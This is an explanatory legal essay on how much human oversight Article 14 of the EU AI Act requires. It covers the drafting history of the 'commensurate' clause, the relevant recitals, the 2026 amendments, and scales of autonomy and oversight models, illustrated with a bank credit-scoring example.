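# How much human oversight the EU AI Act requires: matching oversight to risk, autonomy and context of use

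## Article 14 and the rule that oversight must match the system

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. It bans a few practices, places strict requirements on "high-risk" systems, requires some transparency about others, such as those that generate synthetic images, and leaves most of the rest alone. Human oversight, covered in Article 14, is one of the requirements for high-risk systems, alongside rules on risk management, data quality, documentation, accuracy and cybersecurity.

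Under Article 14(3), oversight measures for high-risk systems must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so the amount of oversight required can vary between systems. Lawmakers did not specify whether greater autonomy calls for more oversight, less oversight or a different kind. Understanding why this is hard to settle requires a few of the Act's legal terms and the rest of Article 14.

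### Which systems, and whose duty

*Article 6*, the classification rule published on the European Commission's AI Act website, sets out two routes into the high-risk class. One is through product safety. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU product laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must pass an independent body's assessment before it goes on sale. Diagnostic software that counts as a medical device can enter the class this way.

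A system can also be high-risk because of how it is used. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Systems on this list are exempt if they pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people. Profiling means, roughly, the automated evaluation of someone's personal circumstances, including their finances, so software that scores individual loan applicants is very unlikely to be exempt, whether it advises or decides.

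Autonomy therefore has very little effect on whether a system is classed as high-risk. A system that only makes recommendations and one that acts by itself can both be high-risk, and Article 14 then applies to both. Any difference in their autonomy has to be taken into account later, under the clause that requires oversight to be commensurate.

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines the two main parties that have these duties. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. If a software company sells a credit-scoring tool to a bank, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds and uses its own tool is both provider and deployer.

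The Act also defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. A rare error that could kill and a common error that costs people a little money may both amount to a serious risk, and the Act gives no formula for comparing them. The definition does not mention autonomy. If autonomy mattered only because it made harm more probable or more severe, the word "risks" in the commensurate clause would already cover it. So either autonomy affects the required oversight in some other way, or lawmakers named it separately for emphasis.

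The Act does not define the remaining factor, "context of use". The closest definition is that of a system's "intended purpose", which includes the specific context and conditions of use that the provider has stated in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider therefore describes part of the context itself.

### The five paragraphs

Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that natural persons (human beings, not companies or other legal entities) can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The word "effectively" rules out some arrangements that would otherwise pass. For example, a reviewer who sees only a green or red light is part of the process but could hardly catch a mistake. Because oversight must be possible during use, thorough testing before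 sale cannot replace it.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. These include risks from using the system as intended and from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning a use outside the intended purpose that ordinary human behaviour makes likely. If the instructions for a credit tool tell loan officers to study each file, and busy officers simply accept the score, that is arguably foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 2 adds that oversight matters in particular where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements. One of the main readings of the commensurate clause starts from this description of residual risk.

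Paragraph 3 contains the clause and lists two types of measure for satisfying it, which the provider may combine. The provider may build measures into the system, where technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. In the credit tool, a built-in measure could be a display of the factors behind each score, or a function that holds back borderline cases until an officer has looked at them. A measure for the bank could be a rule that a senior officer rechecks a sample of refusals every week. In either case, the provider has to identify the measures before the system reaches the market, and so before anyone has seen how a particular bank's staff use it.

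The Commission's website prefaces the article with a short summary, according to which oversight measures should be "proportional" to risks, autonomy and context. The summary has no legal force, and "proportional" does not necessarily mean that more autonomy requires more oversight. Lawyers in the EU commonly use "proportionate" for a burden no heavier than its aim requires, so the word could equally support less oversight for a system that works well without it.

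Paragraph 4 turns to the people who do the overseeing. The provider must supply the system in such a way that they are able:

- to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much;
- to interpret the output correctly;
- to decide in a particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
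- to intervene in its operation, or to halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

These are abilities, and nothing in the list requires a person to approve every output before it takes effect. The whole list applies "as appropriate and proportionate", and how far those words let a provider reduce it directly affects the minimum oversight the Act allows. Automation bias is a concern for every high-risk system, but paragraph 4 singles out the less autonomous kind, which give information or recommendations for people to decide on.

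Paragraph 5 sets a much more specific rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing (for example) their faces with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers the double check disproportionate. Nowhere else in Article 14 did lawmakers fix a number of overseers or require human confirmation before any action. They evidently could have written a similar rule for other high-risk systems but chose the commensurate clause instead.

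### Two ways to refuse a loan

A bank could have two versions of the same credit software that use the same model and are equally accurate. The advisory version recommends refusing an application, and a loan officer decides. The automatic version issues the refusal itself, without any employee opening the file. Both versions are high-risk, and both can wrongly deny someone credit. Does the automatic version need more oversight than the advisory one, less, or a different kind?

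In the automatic version, nobody checks a score before it affects an applicant, so an error in the model reaches everyone it affects. This is a reason to want more oversight. But if the bank assigns an officer to check every refusal before the letter goes out, it has turned the automatic version back into the advisory one. Requiring that check would in effect forbid the automatic version, which Article 14 does not do. The advisory version is also not obviously safer. An officer with eighty files to clear by the afternoon may approve the recommendations without checking them, and the decisions are then automatic in practice even though an officer formally makes them.

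The clause is even harder to apply when its factors support different conclusions. If the automatic version handles only small overdrafts and the advisory version handles mortgages, the severity of the possible harm is a reason to oversee the advisory version more closely, while autonomy, at least on one view of it, is a reason to oversee the automatic one more closely. The clause joins its three factors with "and" but does not rank or weight them.

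Three readings of the clause compete. According to one, more autonomy calls for more oversight, because the more a system does by itself, the more people have to do to keep it in check. According to another, more autonomy permits lighter oversight, so that people may monitor a dependable system and step in when needed where they would otherwise approve each output. The last reading makes residual risk the measure of how much oversight a system needs, and treats autonomy mainly as a guide to which form of oversight can work. (Data protection law has separate rules on decisions made solely by automated means, and the bank must respect those whichever reading is correct.)

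### Dates, and what the 2026 amendment changed

No authority has yet had to choose between these readings, since Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. Parliament adopted the text on 16 June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and it entered into force on 27 July. The stated reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I.

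The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14. Its list of amendments goes from Article 11 to Article 17, and the Commission's consolidated text, which marks amended passages, marks none in Article 14. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes as a whole "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but people who think it demands too little could make the same criticism about the clause requiring commensurate oversight.

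If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to that model only once its design changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep using a credit tool from 2026 well into the 2030s without Article 14 ever applying to it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

The Omnibus changed how the oversight requirement reaches some products. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products listed in Section A of Annex I. For products in Section B, nearly all of the Act, including Article 14, does not apply directly, and corresponding requirements must come through that sector's own legislation. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission must now add requirements on high-risk AI to the EU's machinery regulation, and these must reflect the Act's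 own requirements, offer a consistent level of protection and apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission may repeat the commensurate clause word for word or express the idea in other terms. Its wording will matter more than the text of Article 14 for an AI system that serves as a safety component in an industrial robot.

Medical devices stayed in Section A, so Article 14 is still due to apply to them directly, but this could change in two ways. First, the Omnibus allows the Commission to limit particular requirements, including oversight, for products whose own legislation already protects people at least as well. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. Second, as the Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard Law School explains, the Commission proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices to Section B as part of a separate reform of medical device law, which would end the direct application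 of the high-risk requirements. The law firm Gleiss Lutz took the May 2026 political agreement on the Omnibus to mean that this move would not happen, but that may have been premature. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing and inspection bodies, has warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

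The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. The rest are still in development, so for now anyone who wants to know what "commensurate" requires has to work from the clause's wording and the record of how lawmakers arrived at it.

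## How the wording was drafted and what the recitals add

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained most of Article 14, but not the commensurate clause. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, wrote the clause in autumn 2023, shortly before they reached political agreement on the Act. The negotiating table in which it appears includes no explanation of the new wording. But the idea that oversight should vary between systems is several years older, and its origins offer some clues to what the clause might mean.

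### The Expert Group and the White Paper

In 2018 the Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence to advise it, and in 2019 the group published its non-binding Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. The guidelines describe three models of human oversight and treat oversight as one of several safeguards, needed in different degrees depending on a system's field of application and potential risk. Under the guidelines, other things being equal, "the less oversight a human can exercise over an AI system", the more extensive the testing and the stricter the governance have to be.

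Under this rule, a bank whose software sends out refusals before anyone can look at them would have to test the model harder and control its use more strictly. The Expert Group did not ask for more human oversight in that situation, and could hardly have done so, since the rule applies when people can exercise little of it. Stricter governance may still involve people, such as auditors who review a month's refusals at once. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, read the passage as allowing intensive testing to make up for a deficit in human supervision. That goes a little further than the guidelines, which specify what must follow if people can exercise little oversight but do not say that a company that tests thoroughly may choose to have less.

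The Commission adopted the group's requirements in its White Paper on Artificial Intelligence of February 2020. It accepted that even among high-risk systems the appropriate type and degree of oversight "may vary from one case to another", depending on the intended use and the effects on the people concerned. It then listed four forms that oversight could take, and made clear that there could be others:

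- A person reviews and validates each output before it takes effect, as when an authority refuses someone social security benefits.
- The output takes effect immediately, but a person can review it afterwards, as when a system rejects an application for a credit card.
- A person monitors the system while it runs and can intervene or switch it off, for example with a stop button in a driverless car.
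- The designers impose limits on the system in advance, so that a driverless car stops when visibility is too poor for its sensors.

The credit card example closely resembles the automatic version of the bank's software. The Commission was evidently willing to let a high-risk system refuse credit without prior approval, as long as someone could review the refusal later. Griesel and Matschak are stricter, arguing that there is limited room to choose mild measures because every system under the oversight requirement is already high-risk. They regard all of the White Paper's examples as intensive. Prior approval is intensive, but it is harder to say the same of a limit set at the design stage, which may need no human attention once the car is on the road.

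The four forms of oversight suit systems with very different levels of autonomy, but the Commission named only use and effects, not autonomy, as reasons for choosing between them.

In its 2021 review of the EU's coordinated plan on AI, the Commission took a firmer line on law enforcement, migration and asylum. According to Griesel and Matschak, it wrote that AI should never be a stand-alone decision-maker in these fields and that the final decision should always rest with a human. Lawmakers did not put this into Article 14. If they had, many high-risk systems would have needed human approval for every decision. The one rule in Article 14 that does require human confirmation, the two-person check on biometric matches, does not always apply in those same fields.

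### Five versions of paragraph 3

The 2021 proposal did not require oversight measures to be commensurate with risk, autonomy or context. Its paragraph 3 only listed the two types of measure. Only paragraph 4 allowed flexibility in how much an overseer must be able to do, because its list of abilities applied "as appropriate to the circumstances".

The Council of the EU's (2022) negotiating position had no such clause either. The Council did add the word "proportionate" to paragraph 4, and it no longer expected overseers to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations, only to understand them. One stated aim of the changes to that paragraph was to keep the technical requirements from becoming excessive. This is the clearest sign in the drafting history of concern about too much oversight, but it relates to the list of abilities, not specifically to autonomy.

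In its amendments of 14 June 2023, Parliament became the first institution to tie the oversight requirement to something like autonomy. It wrote "level of automation", and "automation" was later changed to "autonomy". EUR-Lex, the EU's online database of legal texts, prints the amendments beside the Commission's wording. The opening of paragraph 3 changed as follows.

| Version | Wording on how oversight should vary |
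|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | None |
| Council position, December 2022 | None |
| Parliament's amendments, June 2023 | Oversight shall "take into account the specific risks, the level of automation, and context" |
| Draft agreement, November 2023 | Measures shall be "commensurate to the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" |
| Final Act, 2024 | Measures shall be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" |

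The draft agreement comes from the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating table dated 24 November that sets the three institutions' positions side by side. The word "commensurate" appears in none of those positions. An earlier Council note with the same title (2023), dated 25 September, lists the articles that were ready for political confirmation. Article 14 is not on the list, so the word most probably entered between those two dates, in meetings of officials. By 24 November the officials had settled the line and politicians only had to confirm it. The table lists Parliament or the Council as the source of several neighbouring lines but lists no source for this one, which looks like a rewrite of Parliament's three factors.

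In the November note, the Council's presidency also told the member states that it considered the settled lines to be within the Council's negotiating position, as later revised. The presidency therefore probably did not see the clause as a heavy new burden on providers, though its remark covered dozens of articles and is weak evidence of what this clause means. The European Parliament approved the whole Act on 13 March 2024 in its legislative resolution, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).

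Under Parliament's wording, a provider could have considered the level of automation, recorded that it had done so and left its measures unchanged. The negotiators' wording requires the measures to be commensurate, so they must actually fit the system, and an authority can check whether they do.

Parliament had wanted to qualify paragraph 1 as well, so that people could oversee a system effectively "as proportionate to the risks". The negotiators dropped those words and attached the commensurate clause to "the oversight measures". The duty to make effective oversight possible therefore applies in full to every high-risk system, and only the means of achieving it may differ. This counts against reading the Act as allowing a very dependable system to operate without effective oversight.

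Replacing "automation" with "autonomy" can affect the result, though the change may only have been meant to match the Act's definition of an AI system, which refers to "varying levels of autonomy", a phrase that recital 12 explains. In the advisory version of the credit software, the machine does all the analysis. An authority could reasonably have called that a high level of automation, but the level of autonomy is low because nothing happens to the applicant until a loan officer acts.

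### "Commensurate" in German and French

The Act has 24 official language versions, all equally authentic. In *CILFIT* (1982), the EU Court of Justice held that interpreting EU law involves comparing the language versions, so an argument that depends on the English word "commensurate" alone is unreliable.

The French text issued by the Council of the EU (2024) describes the measures as "proportionnées aux risques, au niveau d'autonomie et au contexte d'utilisation". The German text requires them to be "angemessen" (appropriate or adequate). The English "commensurate" is somewhere between the two, since it suggests that one thing matches another in size or degree.

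Read literally, the French wording comes closest to supporting an increase, since measures in proportion to the level of autonomy would seem to increase with it. But the same adjective, "proportionnées", also governs "contexte d'utilisation", and a context of use has no amount that measures could rise or fall with. For that factor at least, the adjective has to mean something like "suited to", which is also the natural meaning of the German. It could still mean "increasing with" for the factors that do have levels, but the reader has to supply that meaning.

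The comparison also counts against reading "commensurate" in paragraph 3 and "proportionate" in paragraph 4 as two different standards, perhaps a demanding one for the measures and a more lenient one for the abilities. The French text uses the same adjective in both places. The German text uses "verhältnismäßig", the standard legal term for proportionate, only in paragraph 4. But "angemessen", the word in paragraph 3, is hardly stricter, and German lawyers use the related noun for the last step of the proportionality test. Neither version states that oversight must increase with autonomy, and neither rules it out.

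### What the recitals contribute

The Act begins with 180 recitals, which are numbered statements of the reasons for its rules. Seven of them relate to human oversight. Of these, only recital 27 mentions autonomy, and it refers to the personal autonomy of human beings, not the autonomy of an AI system.

Recital 26 sets out the Act's risk-based approach, under which the type and content of the rules should match the intensity and scope of the risks. Lawmakers used it to justify the Act's risk classes. The recital does not extend this logic to differences among high-risk systems, though doing so seems natural.

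Recital 27 recalls the Expert Group's guidelines and their seven principles, which it describes as non-binding. It summarises the principle on human agency and oversight as meaning that people should be able to control and oversee AI systems appropriately. The summary omits the rule that less oversight requires more testing, so anyone who relies on that rule has to go back to the guidelines themselves, which have even less legal force than a recital.

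Recitals 64 to 66 explain the requirements for high-risk systems as a group. Under recital 64, the requirements should apply in light of the system's intended purpose, its context of use and the provider's risk management, and the provider's measures should be proportionate and effective. Under recital 65, risk management is a continuous process throughout the system's life, and providers should document and explain the measures they choose. If a credit model becomes less accurate in a recession, for example, the provider would have to reassess the risk and, presumably, the oversight measures. Recital 66 lists human oversight with data quality, documentation, accuracy and the other requirements, and describes them all as necessary. This limits the Expert Group's rule under the Act, because a provider that has to meet every requirement cannot substitute excellent testing for oversight.

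Under Recital 91, deployers should ensure that the people who carry out oversight have the necessary competence, "in particular an adequate level of AI literacy", together with training and authority. The adequate level presumably depends on the system, but the recital does not link it to autonomy.

Under Recital 73, the only one of the seven devoted to oversight, the provider should guarantee, where appropriate, that the system has built-in operational constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself". These constraints bind the system, not the people in charge of it. In the automatic credit software, one could prevent the system from refusing a mortgage without an officer's involvement, whatever score the model produces. As with the White Paper's driverless car that stops in poor visibility, people exercise their control in advance. The phrase matters most for systems that act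 by themselves, since a system that only gives advice has few actions to constrain. It was already in the 2021 proposal, so lawmakers cannot have written it to explain a clause added later.

The system should also be "responsive to the human operator". If an officer orders the software to stop sending refusals, it must stop. An operator can have this power without approving or even reading each letter. The same sentence of the recital requires overseers to have competence, training and authority, so an employee who could see a problem but had no power to reverse it would not be enough. Because "and" joins these elements, built-in constraints seem to supplement capable overseers rather than replace them.

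Finally, the recital calls for mechanisms that guide and inform overseers so that they can decide "if, when and how to intervene", or stop the system if it does not perform as intended. A bank might meet this with an alert when the refusal rate in one district suddenly doubles, and instructions for suspending the model there. A person who must approve every output has no need to decide "if" or "when" to intervene, because nothing takes effect without their approval. The recital therefore makes most sense if some high-risk systems run on their own while a person monitors them.

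These expectations apply only "where appropriate" or "as appropriate". *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article in the Polish legal newsletter In Principle, infers that lawmakers did not intend to force every provider of a high-risk system to include these functions. That seems right, although "appropriate" need not leave the choice to the provider. It can equally mean that a function is required whenever the nature of the system calls for it.

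### How much weight a recital carries

The Court of Justice gives recitals a limited role. In *Casa Fleischhandels* (1989), it held that a recital may help interpret a rule but cannot be a rule itself. In *Nilsson* (1998), it ruled that a preamble has no binding legal force and cannot justify departing from the act's provisions. In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), it ruled that a preamble cannot support an interpretation clearly contrary to the wording of those provisions.

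Recital 73 therefore cannot create a separate duty to build unbreakable constraints into high-risk systems, but it can help to show that such constraints count among the "measures identified and built" into a system under paragraph 3. The newsletter In Principle uses recitals in a similar way. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to competent people, but it does not plainly require them to exercise oversight. In Principle concludes that they must, relying on recitals 66 and 73 together with other articles. This is a legitimate use of recitals because the wording of Article 26 allows that reading.

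Drafting papers are an even less certain guide. In *Wightman* (2018) the Court accepted that a provision's origins may be relevant to interpreting it. But in *Antonissen* (1991) it refused to rely on a statement in the Council's minutes that the provision's wording did not refer to. A court could use the 2023 negotiating table to confirm an interpretation that Article 14 already supports, but probably not to add a direction that the clause lacks.

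### Which readings the history favours

Two amendments that Parliament failed to get into the Act would have partly settled the matter, in opposite directions. One would have added to paragraph 2 that oversight matters particularly where decisions based solely on automated processing have legal or otherwise significant effects on people, such as an automatic refusal of credit. Those who hold that more autonomy calls for more oversight could have relied on it directly. The other would have made an exception to the stop button requirement where human interference "increases the risks or would negatively impact the performance" of the system. That would have helped those who think a dependable system should have lighter oversight.

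Their absence is weak evidence of what the negotiators intended. Negotiators drop text for many reasons, and they may have thought that "level of autonomy" already covered solely automated decisions.

On balance, the drafting history best supports the reading based on residual risk. The reference to persisting risks in paragraph 2 survived in substance from the 2021 proposal to the final Act, and the Expert Group had also judged oversight in relation to the other safeguards. However, this reading does not explain well why lawmakers named autonomy separately from risk. The view that more autonomy calls for more oversight can explain that choice, but it has little other support in the drafting record. There is some support for the view that more autonomy permits lighter oversight in the White Paper's credit card example and recital 73, which both leave room for systems that act without prior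 approval. But neither treats autonomy itself as a reason to require less of the people overseeing the system.

None of the earlier versions ranked the factors either.

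## Levels of autonomy and models of oversight

The commensurate clause requires oversight to match a system's "level of autonomy", but the Act does not list levels or define autonomy. Article 3(1) comes closest to a definition, describing an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels ..." that infers from its inputs how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Recital 12 explains the phrase as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and "capabilities to operate without human intervention".

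### What counts as autonomy under the Act

The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) describe a range from systems whose every function is operated by hand to systems that run without any human involvement. The requirement of autonomy excludes only systems designed to be operated entirely by hand, although other parts of the definition exclude more, such as software that merely executes rules written by people. A system still has some independence if a person has to type in every input, as long as it generates an output, even just a recommendation, that nobody controlled manually or specified exactly.

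Both versions of the bank's credit software easily meet this test. It is harder to say how much they differ in autonomy, because the guidelines contain two ideas of it. If autonomy means producing an output without help, the two versions are equally autonomous, since the same model calculates the same score in each. If it means running without people, the automatic version is much more autonomous, since nobody acts between the score and the letter. The guidelines also link autonomy to a system's ability to interact with its external environment, which slightly favours the second idea. The advisory version's score reaches only a loan officer, while the automatic version's refusal reaches the applicant.

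The European Commission treats human involvement as either direct, as with manual controls, or indirect, through automated controls that let people delegate tasks or supervise operations.

The guidelines address oversight in one paragraph, which states that systems in high-risk areas that can operate with little or no human intervention "may, under certain conditions, trigger additional potential risks" and raise questions of human oversight, and that providers should consider the level of autonomy when they devise oversight measures. This comes closest to the view that more autonomy calls for more oversight, but "may" and "under certain conditions" leave plenty of room for exceptions.

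### How graded scales work

Engineers have graded automation for decades. According to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), Sheridan and Verplank devised a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea vehicles. Parasuraman and colleagues later refined it to grade each stage of a task separately, from gathering and analysing information to choosing and carrying out an action. The advisory credit software would score high on analysis and low on carrying out the decision.

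At level 5 of this scale, the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves. At level 6, it carries out the suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that this change alters the kind of role the person has, although on the scale it is a step like any other. If a loan officer falls ill, for example, the computer's suggested refusals wait for her approval at level 5 but are all sent out at level 6 once the time to veto them has passed.

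The best-known scale is for cars. SAE, an engineering standards body, sets it out in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), with six levels numbered 0 to 5. At level 2, according to *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021), the car steers and controls its speed under limited conditions while the driver does the rest and supervises. At level 3, the system does all the driving under such conditions, but the definition in *An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning* (2020) requires the user to be ready to respond when the system requests help. At level 4, nobody has to be ready to respond, and at level 5 the system can also drive under all conditions.

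These definitions depend on what the driver is expected to do, so a level 2 car remains level 2 even if its driver falls asleep. The higher levels demand less of the user by definition, but the scale does not establish whether that is safe or whether someone else should oversee the car.

The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, available in Britain as BSI's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), defines "autonomy" much more narrowly. Its table has seven levels. At level 3, "conditional automation", an outside agent stands ready to take over. At level 5, "full automation", the system performs its whole mission without intervention. Only level 6 is called autonomy, and a system at that level can change its own goals or intended domain of use without outside control. The automatic credit software cannot decide to start selling insurance, so it would be automated but not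 autonomous. If Article 14 used this definition, the level of autonomy would hardly distinguish one high-risk system from another. The European Commission mentions the standard when it explains "inference", but relies on recital 12 for autonomy.

AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps using tools such as a web browser, have scales of their own. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They name each level after the user's role:

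1. As an operator, the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over the agent's part at any time.
3. As a consultant, the user gives feedback and preferences to an agent that leads the work. The user can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to take control.
4. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or wants permission for a consequential action.
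5. As an observer, the user can read the activity logs and switch the agent off, but cannot otherwise influence it.

The names of the levels can be misleading. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares this scale with an earlier one by Morris and colleagues, in which "consultant" is level 2 and refers to the AI. On the newer scale, a loan officer who must approve every refusal is closer to an "operator" than an "approver", because at level 1, the operator level, the agent may suggest actions but carries out none without approval.

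Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. Developers can use the same model and tools to build an agent at any of the five levels. A program that runs calculations in the background all day without supervision is highly autonomous, though it can do very little. This helps explain why lawmakers might have listed autonomy separately from risk, since a system can be high in either one and low in the other.

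### In the loop, on the loop, over the loop and in command

Much writing on oversight uses a different vocabulary, which describes where a person stands in relation to the system's operation.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve or decide each output before it takes effect. In the bank, a loan officer sees one application at a time, with its score and preferably the reasons for it, and decides before the applicant hears anything. If she rejects a refusal letter, the bank never sends it. But her role does not by itself give her any power over letters she has already approved.

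With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene or reverse its outputs. The bank's employee sees refusal rates, alerts and perhaps a sample of files. If something looks wrong, he can stop further letters and reopen a refused application. How much a person can undo depends on the harm. An insulin dose, for example, cannot be taken back once it has been given.

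Baum and Laux divide this kind of oversight by timing. In the synchronous form, a person can step in before an output takes effect, even if the output is delayed. A bank that holds its refusal letters overnight so that someone can pull them before morning still has synchronous oversight. In the asynchronous form, a person reviews past decisions, for example once a week, and adjusts the system for the future. In the anticipatory form, people set limits in advance and revise them based on how the system behaves. The built-in constraints of recital 73 could qualify, but only if someone can revise them during the system's life. Otherwise Baum and Laux regard them as ordinary design.

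"Over the loop" has no settled meaning. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, guidance from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), uses it as a synonym for "on the loop", where a person supervises the system, can adjust settings while it runs, and can take over when something unexpected happens. The framework's example is a driver who changes a navigation system's route because of congestion. Serco's *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL) Systems*, a company web page, uses the term for strategic oversight, in which people define the framework the system operates in. People in this strategic role would mostly see summaries and act before launch or at reviews, so they could change only what the system does later, not what it is doing now.

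With a human in command, people control the system's overall activity and decide when and how to use it. The bank's head of lending sees totals, complaints and audit results, and acts before launch and periodically afterwards. She can withdraw the software or restrict it to small overdrafts, but neither step gives the loan to an applicant who was wrongly refused.

Other sources divide the models of oversight differently. The European Commission's web page *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which presents the High-Level Expert Group's 2019 guidelines, lists in-the-loop, on-the-loop and in-command as ways to ensure oversight. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), uses the same three terms in its compliance guide but defines them differently. In one military usage, a user on the loop controls only the planning, according to *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant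 Responses?* (Cowen and Williams, 2021).

| Source | In the loop | On the loop | Over the loop | In command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Group, 2019 | People can intervene in every decision cycle | People can intervene during design and monitor operation | Not used | People oversee the overall activity and decide when and how to use the system |
| PDPC | Nothing happens without a person's affirmative action | Same as over the loop | People supervise and can take over | Not used |
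| AESIA | A person intervenes in every action, beforehand | A person reviews automated actions afterwards and can reverse them | Not used | People make the critical decisions and bear final responsibility |
| Baum and Laux | No output is possible without the person | The process runs by itself, but a person can prevent, change or override outputs | Not used | Not used |
| Cowen and Williams | The user has complete control to start or stop the automation | The user controls only the planning | Not used | Not used |

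The Expert Group's in-the-loop model requires only that people can intervene in each decision, while the Singaporean one requires them to act. An employee who can stop the automatic credit software but approves nothing would be in the loop for Cowen and Williams and on the loop for Baum and Laux. AESIA's guide is itself inconsistent. Its introduction follows the Expert Group and describes "human control" as intervening during a system's life cycle and monitoring its operation, but a later chapter describes on-the-loop oversight as a review after the fact. A promise of "a human on the loop" therefore means very little unless the provider explains what that person sees, when they can act and what they can undo.

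Article 14 uses none of these labels. Its paragraph 4 lists abilities that overseers should have, and some fit more than one model, since a person can override an output before or after it takes effect. Baum and Laux nevertheless argue that Article 14 requires a form of on-the-loop control. In their view, an overseer stands outside a process and can correct it, whereas someone who must click for the process to continue is part of it. One person can do both jobs, but they may lose the critical distance needed for oversight if they also run the process. AESIA, by contrast, usually recommends in-the-loop control for high-risk systems.

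In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) consider oversight effective if the overseer has enough power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and fitting intentions for the role. Someone who can only watch fails the first condition, whatever their job title. The power an overseer needs varies by system. A factory robot might require a stop button, but for software that assesses university applications, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the output and report problems to the provider.

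The labels also depend on where one draws the boundaries of the process. In an example from Baum and Laux, a car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency before anyone could react. The driver is in the loop for lane changes, on the loop for the route, and has at most anticipatory control over braking, by adjusting the settings in advance. In the advisory credit software, the loan officer takes part in the loan decision but has no role in calculating the score. Courts may care about that calculation, since in *SCHUFA*, as Baum and Laux note, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under data protection law.

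### Singapore's matrix

The Singaporean framework also offers a method for choosing between three models: in the loop, over the loop, and out of the loop, where the system has full control and nobody can override it. A company rates the probability that a decision will cause harm and the severity of that harm as either high or low, which gives four combinations.

The framework does not simply assign a model to each combination. In its worked example, an online shop wants to recommend food automatically. A bad recommendation does little harm, partly because customers still make the final decision about whether to buy, so the shop can leave people out of the loop even if mistakes are likely. A loan applicant who is refused does not get to make the final decision.

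According to the PDPC, companies may also consider whether the harm is physical, whether it is reversible, whether the people affected can seek redress, and whether human involvement is feasible. In high-speed finance, for example, a person cannot feasibly approve every trade. For safety-critical systems, the PDPC recommends that a person be able to take control, with enough information to make meaningful decisions, or to shut the system down safely if taking control is impossible.

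A company can also use different kinds of oversight for different parts of one product. Suade Labs, whose software helps financial firms comply with regulation, keeps people in the loop for the results, because interpreting them takes expertise and mistakes are expensive. It keeps people over the loop for tuning the model, so they can adjust whether the model errs towards false alarms or missed problems.

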